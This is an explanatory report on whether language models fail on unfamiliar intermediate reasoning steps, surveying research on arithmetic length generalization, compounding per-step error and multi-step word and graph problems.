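# Whether step-level distribution shift in arithmetic carries over to natural-language reasoning

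## What would make a reasoning step unfamiliar?

Step-level distribution shift occurs when an AI system breaks a hard problem into small steps and some of those steps are unlike anything in its training data, which can make its reasoning go wrong. The clearest cases come from arithmetic, where bigger numbers produce intermediate results longer than any the system was trained on. It is less clear whether multi-part questions, difficult proofs and long computer tasks also produce unfamiliar steps, and the answer depends a good deal on what "unfamiliar" means.

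### Why write the steps out at all?

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. It answers a question by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. After this initial training, called pre-training, developers often use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

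Early language models tended to answer word problems immediately. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got better answers by first showing the model a few worked examples. One question was about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Without worked examples, the model answered 27. With them, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. This written working is called a *chain of thought*. It more than doubled the largest models' scores on one benchmark of word problems, but it helped very little or did harm on problems that need only one step. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, because a model that wrote a row of dots instead of the working did about as well as one that answered directly.

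A *reasoning model* is a language model that has learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to write out long reasoning before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on one widely used reasoning model, notes that habits such as self-checking appeared during training without anyone teaching them directly. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) describes the resulting chains of reasoning as a mixture of hypotheses, calculations, revisions and checks, and counts each paragraph as a step.

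Writing out intermediate steps helps partly because it gives the model more computation. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it applies only a fixed depth of computation to each token. According to the theory reviewed in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems within reach of shallow circuits. If it can write a number of steps proportional to the length of the input, using the text as working memory, it can also solve problems that probably require one operation after another.

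Whether a step is unfamiliar also depends on the training data, which matters more here. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give the example of a question about the climate of France's capital. Encyclopedia pages on countries name the capital, and pages on cities describe the climate, but few pages connect France directly with the weather in Paris. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can reach the answer through two associations it has seen often. The researchers tested this idea by training transformers on artificial data from networks of 100 two-valued variables. Each sample showed only a cluster of neighbouring variables, and 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared together. The models estimated one member of such a pair from the other more accurately when they first generated the variables in between. Generating those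 variables helped only when the training data came in local clusters.

So it is reasonable to hope that a hard problem is just a new arrangement of old steps, but the same result holds only if the model has seen every one of those steps.

### From a chain to a shift

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, write the condition down in a convenient form. Let x be the problem, r₁ to rₙ the steps, and y the final answer. The probability that a model produces the whole chain is

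p(r₁, …, rₙ, y | x) = p(r₁ | x) · p(r₂ | x, r₁) · … · p(rₙ | x, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁) · p(y | x, r₁, …, rₙ)

The second factor, for example, is the probability of the second step given the problem and the first step. The equation is the chain rule of probability, so it doesn't assume that the steps are independent, and it holds for both familiar and unfamiliar problems.

A *step* is one unit of written reasoning that turns the current state into the next. For an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a web browser), a step is one action. The *intermediate state* is everything to the right of the bar: the problem, the results so far and, for an agent, its surroundings, such as the files on the computer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* that if a system discards the working and passes on only an extracted result, the state is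 just that result.

A harder problem may take a model through states and steps that differ from those in its training. This difference is called *step-level distribution shift*. A state should count as unfamiliar only if it is new in some way that affects the next step, since almost any state that includes several paragraphs of text is probably new word for word. The distinction matters for human oversight of AI because people can often check one small step in a piece of work that they couldn't judge as a whole. If hard problems contain only familiar steps, supervising easy steps might be enough.

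### Four kinds of shift

Picture a cook who has learned the trade from a few hundred ordinary recipes.

*Content shift* means that a step applies a familiar operation to new objects, as when a recipe calls for the usual peeling and slicing, but of a cactus pad. In reasoning, the new object might be a number with more digits than any in training, or an unfamiliar lemma (an auxiliary result used in a proof).

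*Lookup shift* keeps the operation the same but makes its inputs harder to find, because they sit among more items or further back. For example, the cook now has to find the cumin among two hundred jars instead of ten. Lookup can be a major source of errors. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a word puzzle in which it had to follow 50 actions, 78.6% of its errors came from recalling the wrong name.

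In *history shift*, the operation and its inputs are familiar, but the text before them is longer than usual or contains the model's own errors. Because longer text doesn't always involve more reasoning, *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) divides *length generalization* into the ability to handle longer text and the ability to handle more reasoning steps. This report uses the term only for the second, meaning success on problems that need more steps than those in training.

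In a *choice shift*, each possible step is familiar, but choosing between them is harder because there are more of them or because the benefit of the right one appears only later. The cook can make every dish in a twelve-course dinner, but has to choose which one to start at noon and doesn't find out until eight o'clock whether it was a good choice.

These kinds of unfamiliarity can occur together, and which ones occur depends partly on how the reasoning is divided into steps. Suppose a model has multiplied numbers of up to four digits and now has to multiply two eight-digit numbers. If it does so in a single step, the content is new. If it works digit by digit, each small product is familiar, but the model has to pick the right pair from more digits and keep a longer record. The smaller steps replace a content shift with a lookup shift and perhaps a history shift. *The Imitation Game* (2025)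 takes this division to its limit by making a model write its reasoning as tiny, uniform read-and-write operations, in imitation of a Turing machine (an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape). After fine-tuning on such chains, Qwen2.5-7B improved consistently on longer problems. The paper also reports that removing any core part of the format badly hurt performance on long problems.

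### Failure without any shift

Suppose a harder problem just has more steps, all of them familiar. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) analyze this case in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* under two simplifying assumptions. Each step is correct with the same probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake, so one error makes the whole task fail. Each factor in the chain then equals p, so the probability of getting n steps right is pⁿ.

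The *horizon length* is the number of steps that a model completes without error at a stated success rate s, usually 50%. Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5 this is 0.693 / 0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Per-step accuracy p | Success at 10 steps | Success at 100 steps | Success at 1,000 steps | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | under 0.01% | practically 0% | 7 steps |
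| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

When accuracy is near perfect, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate tenfold makes the horizon ten times longer. A test of single steps would show almost no difference between 99% and 99.9% accuracy.

Falling accuracy on harder problems does not by itself show that their steps are unfamiliar. In the table, the 99% model solves 90% of 10-step problems, 13% of 200-step problems, and less than 1% of 500-step problems. Yet by construction, the long problems contain nothing the model hasn't learned, and step 500 is exactly as easy as step 1.

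Real systems break both assumptions. For example, reasoning models check their work. Liu and colleagues analyse a procedure that checks each step and retries after a rejection, up to R times. If the check rejects an attempt with probability at most ρ, and at most a fraction α of accepted results are wrong, the chance of completing N steps correctly is at least [(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ. In their hypothetical example of 100 steps, half of all attempts fail the check, 2 in 10,000 accepted results are wrong, and the system may try each step up to 12 times. It finishes correctly more than 95% of the time, using fewer than 200 attempts on average. This is far better than the simple baseline, but the guarantee is still a constant raised to the power of the number of steps. More retries make the system less likely to get stuck but don't catch wrong results that pass the check.

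Some parts of a text are also riskier than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that only about 5% to 10% of tokens really depend on distant context, so calculations shouldn't give every token the same chance of error. If the number of these tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text, the chance of success falls more slowly than pⁿ. This is a good reason not to count tokens as steps. But falling accuracy still doesn't show that steps are unfamiliar, since even a fixed error rate at these tokens lowers accuracy as their number grows.

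### What to measure instead

The shape of the decline may tell us more than the decline itself. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, examined this shape using data from METR, which tests AI agents on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long people need for them. A constant failure rate fitted the data roughly as well as METR's own curve. It would also explain how an agent can manage a day's work but not two, since an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday would have a 25% chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. He wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a more flexible curve, fitted by Gus Hamilton, had persuaded him that agents fail less often per minute as a task goes on.

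Such a curve mixes different tasks, a problem Ord had raised in a footnote to the first paper. Suppose that half the tasks have a constant per-step accuracy of 0.99 and the other half a constant 0.9. Averaged over all tasks, accuracy on the first step is 0.945. By the fifty-first step, nearly every run on the harder tasks has failed, and accuracy among the surviving runs is 0.989. The agent appears to improve, though its accuracy within each task has not changed. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves the stronger result that a success curve of either commonly used form, however precisely measured, cannot rule out a failure rate that *rises* within each task.

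A sign of unfamiliar steps is a fall in *per-step accuracy*, the probability that a step is correct given the state before it. Each step has to be graded from the state in which it began, or one early error will count against every later step. Sinha and colleagues grade steps this way and find that accuracy falls as steps accumulate. One also has to compare steps of the same type, because a long problem may contain a larger share of difficult steps, which would lower the average even if the model handled each type as well as before.

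Zhao's own experiment deals with this by placing the same steps in a short task and a long one. The model receives a starting number and two lists. At each step it multiplies the latest result by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in the other. All results stay between 0 and 9, so the numbers never get longer, and the 24-step task is the first half of the 48-step task. In a pilot, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued to 48 steps.

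A later experiment on the same model investigated the cause. Lengthening the lists while keeping the number of requested steps fixed lowered accuracy on the first 24 steps by 11.5 percentage points, although it added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for more steps had a small effect that could have been due to chance. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of a larger drop. These results look like lookup shift, but the longer lists also led Qwen3-8B to write 1.42 times as much text, so the longer history may also have contributed.

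A fall in per-step accuracy also doesn't establish a distribution shift. A longer list may just be harder to search, even for a model trained on many long lists, and the experiment doesn't show which lists were in Qwen3-8B's training data. Establishing a shift requires controlling that data, which is much easier with arithmetic than with ordinary prose.

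## What goes wrong in the steps when numbers get larger?

In arithmetic, one can list every step that short problems contain and check whether longer problems contain any others. The result of this check differs between the school methods for addition and multiplication.

### Adding and multiplying by hand

Column addition of 29 and 57 starts with 9 + 7 = 16, so we write 6 and carry 1. Then 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 86. Each step takes two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible steps. Sums of three-digit numbers include all of them, because the tens column can contain any two digits, with or without a carry. A model that knows these 200 steps needs no others to add twenty-digit numbers.

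As numbers get larger, the digits that must be added together move farther apart, which is a lookup shift. Counting the plus sign, digits with the same place value are 4 positions apart in 123 + 567, but 21 positions apart when both numbers have twenty digits.

Multiplication by whole partial products is different. To work out 23 × 47, one multiplies 23 by 7 to get 161 and by 40 to get 920, then adds the two to get 1,081. The same method applied to 2345 × 6789 begins with 2345 × 9 = 21,105 and ends with a total of 15,920,205. If a model has practised only on numbers of up to two digits, the largest possible partial product in its practice problems is 99 × 90 = 8,910, and the largest possible total is 99 × 99 = 9,801. The number 21,105 could not have come up in any of those problems, so this is a content shift.

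Splitting multiplication into single-digit steps removes the unfamiliar numbers. For 2345 × 9, the first step is 5 × 9 = 45 (write 5, carry 4), the next is 4 × 9 + 4 = 40 (write 0, carry 4), and so on. The carry never exceeds 8, so there are at most 10 × 10 × 9 = 900 different steps, however long the numbers are. But longer numbers need more of them, with 4 for 23 × 47 and 16 for 2345 × 6789. The model also has to add up the partial products. Adding the four partial products of 2345 × 6789 at once would bring back unfamiliar steps, since a column of four digits can produce larger carries than a column of two. Adding them one at a time to a running total avoids this but takes even more steps.

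### Scratchpads for addition

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) let language models write out such working in what they called a *scratchpad*. They further trained pre-trained models with between 2 million and 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 100,000 sums of up to eight digits. Some models learned to write out the column method and others to give the answer immediately. On sums of nine and ten digits, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, even at the largest size, while those with one did better the larger they were.

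In a workshop abstract, Nye and co-authors hoped that supervising the intermediate steps might teach a model how to get from small computations to larger ones, since each step is easier to predict than the answer. The addition results support this, though only for one or two extra digits. Models had to write the steps down to benefit from them. When the researchers took scratchpad-trained models and retrained them to answer directly, the earlier training gave no significant advantage. According to *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, worked steps also raise accuracy and reduce the number of examples needed, even without pre-training.

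The scratchpad's layout makes the next pair of digits easier to find, because each new line copies out the digits still to be added and the pair is always at the right-hand end of the two numbers. But larger numbers make the lines longer to copy. Not counting carries, a line in an eight-digit sum has at most 16 digits, whereas the first four lines of a ten-digit sum have 20, 19, 18 and 17. The model has learned all the additions it needs, but it has never copied lines this long.

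### Multiplication and the edge of the training data

Models did much worse on multiplication. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-4, without further training, got 59% of three-by-three-digit multiplications right. They then trained GPT-3, an earlier model, on written-out solutions to problems of up to three digits by two. It became almost perfect on problems of these sizes but failed on larger ones. Continuing the training for 40 passes through the data, at a cost of $40,000, did not improve its results on the larger problems. Training on every size was not feasible, because by their count there are 8.1 billion five-by-five-digit problems, compared with 8,100 two-by-two-digit ones.

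Something about the steps must have changed, because a fixed error rate per step can't explain such a sudden drop. A three-by-two-digit problem needs six small products, and a three-by-three-digit problem needs nine. If a model solves 99% of the smaller problems, the same error rate per product would let it solve about 98.5% of the larger ones.

The format of the solutions suggests that the final addition goes wrong. In the sample that Dziri and colleagues print, 35 × 90, the working goes digit by digit at first, with carries, then joins the digits into whole partial products and adds these in a single step. Going from three-by-two-digit to three-by-three-digit problems raises the number of partial products from two to three, and the maximum length of their total from five digits to six. So the last step is a content shift, even though the small products are familiar. The experiment doesn't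 show how much of the failure this explains, because the text also got longer and the digits harder to find.

Dziri and colleagues also classified the errors in the working, treating each solution as a network of values, each calculated from earlier ones. In the 23 × 47 example, if the model writes 23 × 7 = 164, that is a *local error*, because the inputs are right but the calculation is wrong. If it then adds 164 and 920 correctly to get 1,084, that is a *propagation error*, a correct calculation with a wrong input. If it instead writes the true answer, 1,081, that is a *restoration error*, because the value is right but doesn't follow from the working.

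For both GPT-4 with worked examples in the prompt and a fine-tuned GPT-3, nearly all values early in the calculation were fully correct, but almost none of the later ones were. Errors carried over from earlier steps usually outnumbered errors made within a step. The researchers concluded that the models could carry out single steps but couldn't combine them into a whole solution.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because propagation errors would accumulate even if the model handled every step equally well, and the paper gives each kind of error as a share of all values at a given depth. Suppose that at some depth 90% of values have wrong inputs, 5% are local errors and 5% are fully correct. The model has then failed on half of the steps that it began with correct inputs, even though local errors make up only 5% of all values.

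The calculations behind correct answers had appeared in the training data significantly more often than those behind wrong answers. Step-level distribution shift would predict this, but it could also be because short, simple calculations are probably both more common and easier. The model had not trained on four-by-two-digit problems. When it answered them correctly, its working contained at least one error 82.3% of the time, so a correct answer is poor evidence that a model can do the steps.

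### When the model learns the number of steps

Some failures outside the training range occur without bigger objects or longer searches. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* studies these with strings of letters and two main operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Applying them in that order turns APPL into NCCY and then CCYN.

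The researchers trained two existing models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, on problems with exactly two operations. Both models then solved 100% of new two-operation problems but none of the one-operation problems. The smaller model also solved none of the three-operation problems, and the larger solved 0.26% of them.

The failure on one operation is more revealing because a shorter problem can't contain a longer number or a more distant input. In one example, a model trained to apply the 13-place shift twice was asked to shift AABD once, which gives NNOQ. It padded its working to eight letters and answered AABD, the result of shifting twice. Similarly, a model trained on four-letter strings cut its answer to four letters when given a five-letter string.

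This behavior was consistent with the models' training data. If every example has two operations, "apply the operations listed" and "apply two operations" fit the data equally well. When the training data mixed problems with different numbers of operations, a larger share of one-operation examples improved performance on one-operation problems and worsened it on two-operation problems.

The paper also includes a fairly pure case of content shift. A model trained on strings of the letters A to M had to move the first letter of NNNQ to the end, and it wrote AACE. The operation is the same for every letter, but the model had not learned it in that general form.

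This setting is very small and artificial, with strings of two to six letters. The models have between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and most were trained only on these puzzles. An ordinary language model has been trained on every letter and digit in many contexts, so an unfamiliar lemma is unlikely to disrupt its reasoning as badly as N disrupted that of a model trained on A to M. The two larger models had ordinary pre-training, but were then trained on about three million examples in one rigid format. Their collapse may reflect the effects of this uniform training more than how they reasoned before it.

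### Conditions for handling longer problems

The ambiguity between "as many as listed" and "two" is quite general. In *Generalizing Reasoning Problems to Longer Lengths*, Xiao and Liu (2025) prove that for any function on inputs of up to N tokens, infinitely many functions agree with it on those inputs but differ on longer ones. Short examples alone therefore can't determine which function a model should learn. Something else has to favour the right one, and over three papers, Xiao and Liu worked out when the way the steps are written can do so.

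One condition is that a step has finitely many possible inputs. Xiao and Liu (2023), in *Conditions for Length Generalization in Learning Reasoning Skills*, show that if training covers all of these inputs, some function gets every step right. If training misses any, a function can fit all the training data and still be wrong on every missing input. Column addition meets the condition because each step has only 200 possible inputs, but multiplication by whole partial products doesn't, because partial products can be arbitrarily long.

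The model also has to find the inputs. For this the researchers define R, the greatest distance between two elements that the same step uses. If d(v, v′; s) is the number of places between elements v and v′ in a written problem s, then

R = sup d(v, v′; s)

taken over all problems s and all pairs v, v′ that belong to the same step. Here sup means the smallest number that no distance exceeds, or infinity if the distances have no limit.

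If R is finite, a window of 4R + 1 elements is always enough to decide whether the element at its centre takes part in the next step. In the expression e × a + b + c × d, each operation covers three neighbouring elements, so R = 2. Looking two places to either side of b shows only a + b + c, which leaves out whether a belongs to a multiplication that has to come first. Checking that takes two more places on each side, which makes nine elements, or 4 × 2 + 1. With brackets, as in (3 + 2), R is 4 and the window has 17 elements. A small transformer trained on bracketed expressions of fewer than 20 elements, using only the numbers 0 to 6, solved every test expression of up to 99 elements.

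For addition, R depends on how the numbers are laid out. In 285 + 9805 = ?, the two final 5s and the place for the result are up to seven places apart, and this distance grows as the numbers get longer, so R is infinite. If the numbers are written one above the other with their columns aligned, each step needs only one column and its neighbour, so R is 1.

An infinite R doesn't always prevent length generalization. In *A Theory for Length Generalization in Learning to Reason*, Xiao and Liu (2024) introduced a broader condition, *(n, r)-consistency*, which they revised in 2025. Under this condition, a few short pieces of the text, wherever they are, determine what to write next. A *context* is a set of pieces, each r elements long, including an anchor whose central element marks the position to fill in. A context is *consistent* if, in every problem where it occurs, the same element belongs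 in that position after the next step. A way of writing the steps is (n, r)-consistent if every position in every step has a consistent context of at most n pieces.

Ordinary one-line addition fails this test because the same pieces of text can require different next digits. In 123 + 567, the units give 0 and a carry, so the next digit is 2 + 6 + 1 = 9. After its first step, 12342 + 45678 contains the same three pieces ("123", "567", and the carry with its neighbours), but its next digit is 2, because 4 + 7 + 1 = 12. No choice of n and r removes such conflicts.

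Adding a second line of markers fixes this. The line has an I under the digit to take from the first number, a J under the digit to take from the second, and a K under the place for the result. The piece "123" with an I under the 2 can't be confused with the same digits elsewhere, so the format is now (3, 3)-consistent. The digits are still far apart, but the model only has to find three markers, however long the numbers are.

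Multiplication took longer to solve. In 2023, Xiao and Liu tried several formats, including the traditional one, but none worked on longer numbers. One format writes a × b as a + a + a and so on, which requires comparing a growing row of a's with b to decide whether to stop. By 2025 they had a format that multiplies digit by digit and adds each small product to a running total. It has eleven lines, most of them for markers. The table gives results from the 2024 and 2025 papers.

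| Format | R | (n, r)-consistent? | Longest numbers in training | Result on longer numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition in one line | infinite | no | 7 digits | fails |
| Addition in aligned columns | 1 | yes, (1, 3) | 7 digits | 100% up to 20 digits |
| Addition with markers | infinite | yes, (3, 3) | 7 digits | 100% up to 20 digits |
| Multiplication as repeated addition | infinite | no | 5 digits | poor |
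| Multiplication by digits, with markers | infinite | yes, (12, 3) | 5 digits | 100% up to 10 digits |

These results are much better than those of Dziri and colleagues, but Xiao and Liu made the task easier in ways that ordinary reasoning doesn't allow. They designed the markers by hand for each problem and built the network to suit them, with some layers that see only pieces of length r. The network also works from only the current state, not its earlier steps, which rules out most history shift. Even so, Xiao and Liu report imperfect results in division and on even longer numbers.

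The proofs also leave part of the experimental results unexplained. The 2025 theorem shows that a suitable transformer exists, but not that training will find it. The number of possible inputs to a step is finite but can be very large. By the 2024 paper's count, it is up to 17¹⁸, or about 10²², for addition with markers, while the 2025 experiments used 12.8 million training steps for the same task. The network must have learned to ignore most of its input, such as the digits next to the marked ones, and the theorems don't explain how.

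### What this predicts for other kinds of reasoning

The conditions are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary, so a format that breaks them may still work. They also assume that a fixed procedure determines the next step, so they have little bearing on choice shift. Still, they suggest that reasoning outside arithmetic is most at risk where a step's inputs can grow without limit, or can lie any distance apart with nothing in the text to mark them. A large number of steps would not in itself be the problem.

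By this standard, a chain of factual questions looks fairly safe. To find the birthplace of a film's director, a model needs the film's title and then the director's name, and neither gets longer when the chain does. The name also acts as a marker, like the I and J under a sum, because it identifies the fact to look for next. Trouble should begin when two people share a name, or when the facts sit in a long document among many similar ones. Mathematical proofs look riskier. A label such as "Lemma 4" can mark a result from thirty pages earlier, but the expressions in that lemma can be arbitrarily large or unfamiliar. An agent's next action can depend on any file it has opened or changed, and often no marker shows which one matters.

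## Does the failure remain when the steps are written in ordinary language?

One way to test arithmetic in ordinary language is to put larger numbers into familiar word problems. GSM8K is a benchmark of school-level word problems in which about half of the numbers are integers from 0 to 8. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, created GSM-hard by replacing one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits. The story and the required operations stay the same, so only the arithmetic should get harder.

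Codex, an OpenAI model, solved 65.6% of the original problems when it wrote out its reasoning, but only 23.1% of the altered ones. When it instead wrote the solution as a short Python program and left the calculation to a computer, it solved 72.0% of the original problems and 61.2% of the altered ones, so it could usually still work out what to calculate. Putting large numbers into the worked examples in the prompt hardly helped the written reasoning, which scored 23.8% instead of 23.3%.

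This comparison may favor the programs a little. To find the correct answers for GSM-hard, the researchers mostly took programs that Codex had written for the original problems and ran them with the new numbers. If a program had reached the right original answer by faulty reasoning, a model that wrote the same program again would be marked correct. The researchers checked 25 of the programs by hand and found all of them correct.

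They also compared the written reasoning for 25 pairs of problems and found nearly identical plans in 16. This is weaker evidence than the results with programs, because the count includes pairs with matching plans whether or not the arithmetic then failed. In one of the five pairs they print, about a chef buying onions, Codex correctly multiplied 200 by 409,201. They count another pair, about contact lenses, as identical although Codex applied a 10% discount only in the version with the large number. Some of the altered problems make no sense. One describes a rink with 75 bumper cars, of which 9,318,738 are red. Codex answered that −55,828,829 of the cars were yellow, but the correct subtraction gives a different negative number.

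GSM-hard therefore involves much the same content shift as long multiplication, but in word problems. Testing the effect of the prose itself requires problems with more steps, with the objects in each step kept small.

### Losing one's place

Li and colleagues did this with their 50-action coin puzzle. Each sentence says that a named person flips the coin or doesn't, and the model has to work out which side ends up on top. The state after every sentence is either heads or tails, so it can't grow as a partial product does. They tested four open-weight models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters on stories of 10 to 50 actions and on six other tasks. They sorted the errors on each task into five to nine types. The table shows the most common types for Qwen2.5-7B on long problems.

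| Task | Length | Accuracy | Most common errors | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following coin flips | 50 actions | 46.2% | recalling the wrong name | 78.6% |
| Counting objects in a story | 30 sentences | 52.0% | recalling the wrong name | 96.2% |
| Adding and subtracting a list | 50 numbers | 41.0% | recalling the wrong operation | 76.3% |
| Multiplication | 3 by 6 digits | 40.0% | using the wrong digit, misplacing a result | 96.3% |
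| Joining the last letters of words | 10 words | 2.0% | joining the letters wrongly | 52.1% |
| Tracking folder depth in code | 30 operations | 53.0% | recalling the wrong operation, miscalculating | 56.4% |
| Counting students at work in code | 20 students | 1.5% | recalling the wrong time, misjudging a condition | 100% |

The model's errors in the coin puzzle came mostly from writing down the wrong person and so losing its place in the story, rather than from mistakes about the coin. In the paper's ten-action example, only four people take turns, and "Ethan flips" occurs three times. The first time Matthew comes next, the second time Daniel does, and the third time the story ends. It is easy to lose track because the last few words don't determine the next name. The same kind of conflict made one-line addition fail Xiao and Liu's consistency test.

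This looks like lookup shift. The effect of a flip is no harder to work out at the fiftieth action than at the first, but the model has to find the right action among fifty similar ones. The figures don't prove that recall becomes less reliable in longer stories, because a constant error rate of about 1.5% per action would also reduce accuracy to 46.2% over 50 actions. Li and colleagues report how many problems contained each type of error, but not how often the error occurred per step. They also had no record of how many such puzzles were in the models' training data, or how long those puzzles were.

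LLaMA3-8B made 72.4% of its errors in the coin puzzle when copying the final state into its answer, so recall is not the main source of errors in every case.

The letter-joining task is more like arithmetic, because the running result gets one letter longer with every word. The newest of the four models, Qwen3-8B, scored 89.5% to 98.8% on five of the long tasks, even without its long-reasoning mode. But it scored only 53.0% on joining letters and 25.3% on multiplication, the two tasks whose intermediate results keep getting longer. All its letter-joining errors occurred in the joining itself, which suggests a content shift, although spelling is also hard for language models because they read tokens, not single letters. In multiplication, nearly all its errors came from using the wrong digit or misplacing a partial product, so the main difficulty there may be locating the right digits and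 positions.

### Why the wrong name wins

Li and colleagues also looked inside the models. Each layer of a transformer contains several *attention heads*, which bring information from earlier text to the position where the model is writing. Some heads in the later layers of Qwen2.5-7B make the model more likely to output particular tokens. When the model was about to write a wrong name, these heads carried signals for both the wrong name and the right one. In two heads the researchers examined closely, the wrong name ranked 2.47 on average among all possible tokens, and the right name ranked 4.33.

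The balance between the two names depended on heads in earlier layers. One group of these heads supported correct predictions, and an almost entirely separate group supported wrong ones. Setting a single head's output to zero raised the average probability of the right name by about 0.6 for some heads in the second group. The researchers found these heads using only ten errors, but switching off single heads also corrected many errors in a new sample of 100 and left correct predictions intact.

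They then turned this into a method for correcting errors as the model writes. Whenever the model is very uncertain about the next token, a small second model selects which heads to switch off. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on the seven tasks from 41.7% to 48.5%. With an *oracle detector*, which marks the exact places where the model is about to go wrong, average accuracy rose to 61.3%. On the coin puzzle alone, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 81.2%.

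No such oracle exists in practice, since it has to know the correct solution. But if switching off one component is often enough to produce the right name, the step can't have been wholly beyond what the model had learned. Knowing where an error will occur does reveal that the model's first choice is wrong. But when the researchers only removed that choice and let the model pick another token, accuracy rose marginally on the coin puzzle and fell considerably on multiplication. Switching off heads at random also worked less well.

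Li and colleagues suggest that longer problems increase competition between heads because there is more to search through and because the chains are longer than those in training. They didn't test these explanations separately. The method also helped less on more natural text. On Big-GSM, a set of school word problems that need more steps than usual, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy only from 52.7% to 54.4%.

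### Word problems with deeper solutions

A list of fifty coin flips barely counts as ordinary language. In *MathGAP*, Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues (2024) generated problems that read more like schoolbook problems, while controlling the structure of each solution. They represent a solution as a *proof tree*. Its leaves are the facts stated in the problem, and each step combines facts or earlier results into a new result.

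Suppose that Ann has 5 apples, Bo has 3 more than Ann, and Cy has 2 more than Bo. The tree for Cy's apples is *linear*, because each step combines the latest result with one new fact. If the question is instead how many more apples Cy has than Di, and Di's number also takes several steps to work out, the tree is *nonlinear*. The model has to find Cy's total, work out Di's, and then return to Cy's to compare them.

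Accuracy fell as the trees became deeper and wider, and it fell more when they were nonlinear. Complex nonlinear problems were hard even for the most capable models tested.

The models were also sensitive to sentence order. This is more informative than the effect of depth, which a fixed error rate per step could also produce. Reordering the sentences changes only where each fact appears in the text, leaving the facts, numbers and required steps the same.

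*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) tested models on pairs of GSM8K-style problems in which the answer to the first supplies a number needed in the second. If errors simply accumulated, a model that solves 90% of the first problems and 90% of the second ones separately would solve about 81% of the pairs. Most models did worse than the product of their separate accuracies, and the gap was larger for smaller, cheaper and math-specialized models. Both problems in each pair are of a familiar kind, so the trouble comes from joining them. The researchers attribute the gap to distraction by the additional text and poorer reasoning on the second problem, which would make this mainly a history shift.

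### One search problem, two wordings

None of these experiments compares prose directly with a more formal version of the same problem. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, using *graphs*, which are sets of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). They wrote each graph first as a list of number pairs and then as a list of deductions.

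In a small example, the pairs are (2, 3), (4, 1), (3, 6), (5, 4) and (5, 3), and the model has to find a path from 5 to 6. The correct answer is 5, 3, 6. In the prose version, each number becomes an invented word and each pair becomes a sentence such as "If someone is appddi, then they are moeodf." The model is told that Fae has one property, and it must name the next step in a proof that she has another.

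The researchers measure difficulty by *lookahead*, the number of rounds of search needed to decide on the first move. For example, suppose node 5 leads to 4 and 3. One round of search doesn't show which is better, but a second shows that 4 leads only to 1 while 3 leads to 6, so the lookahead is 2. A chain with no branches has a lookahead of 1 however long it is, because there is only one way to go.

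OpenAI's o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 96% on the hard category of NLGraph, an earlier benchmark of such problems. But the average lookahead of these graphs was at most about 1.8, so the researchers built the Deep Reasoning Dataset (DeepRD), which has 2,220 problems. Its branching graphs have lookaheads from 2 to 800 and offer 2, 4, 8 or 16 possible first moves, and its chains are up to 1,536 steps long.

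On the lists of pairs, the reasoning models' accuracy dropped sharply at lookaheads of around 100 to 200, and at lower lookaheads when there were more branches. On the prose deductions, it collapsed at around 16 to 32. OpenAI's larger o3 model, which the researchers tested at lookaheads of 300 and 512, did no better. It scored 10% on the pairs with two branches and zero with more, and it did about as well as chance on the prose.

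The earlier collapse in prose is striking because the prose task requires less. The model only has to name the next step, so guessing between two branches is right half the time, whereas with pairs it has to write out the entire path. But the two versions differ in more than wording. Sentences are much longer than pairs of numbers, which leaves more text to search, and they follow eight different patterns, which makes the text less uniform. The invented words also remove the clues that meaning usually gives. Someone trying to prove that a cat is warm-blooded would look at the rule about mammals first, but "moeodf" gives no such hint. DeepRD therefore shows that the failure persists in sentences, but not how much of the added difficulty comes from ordinary language.

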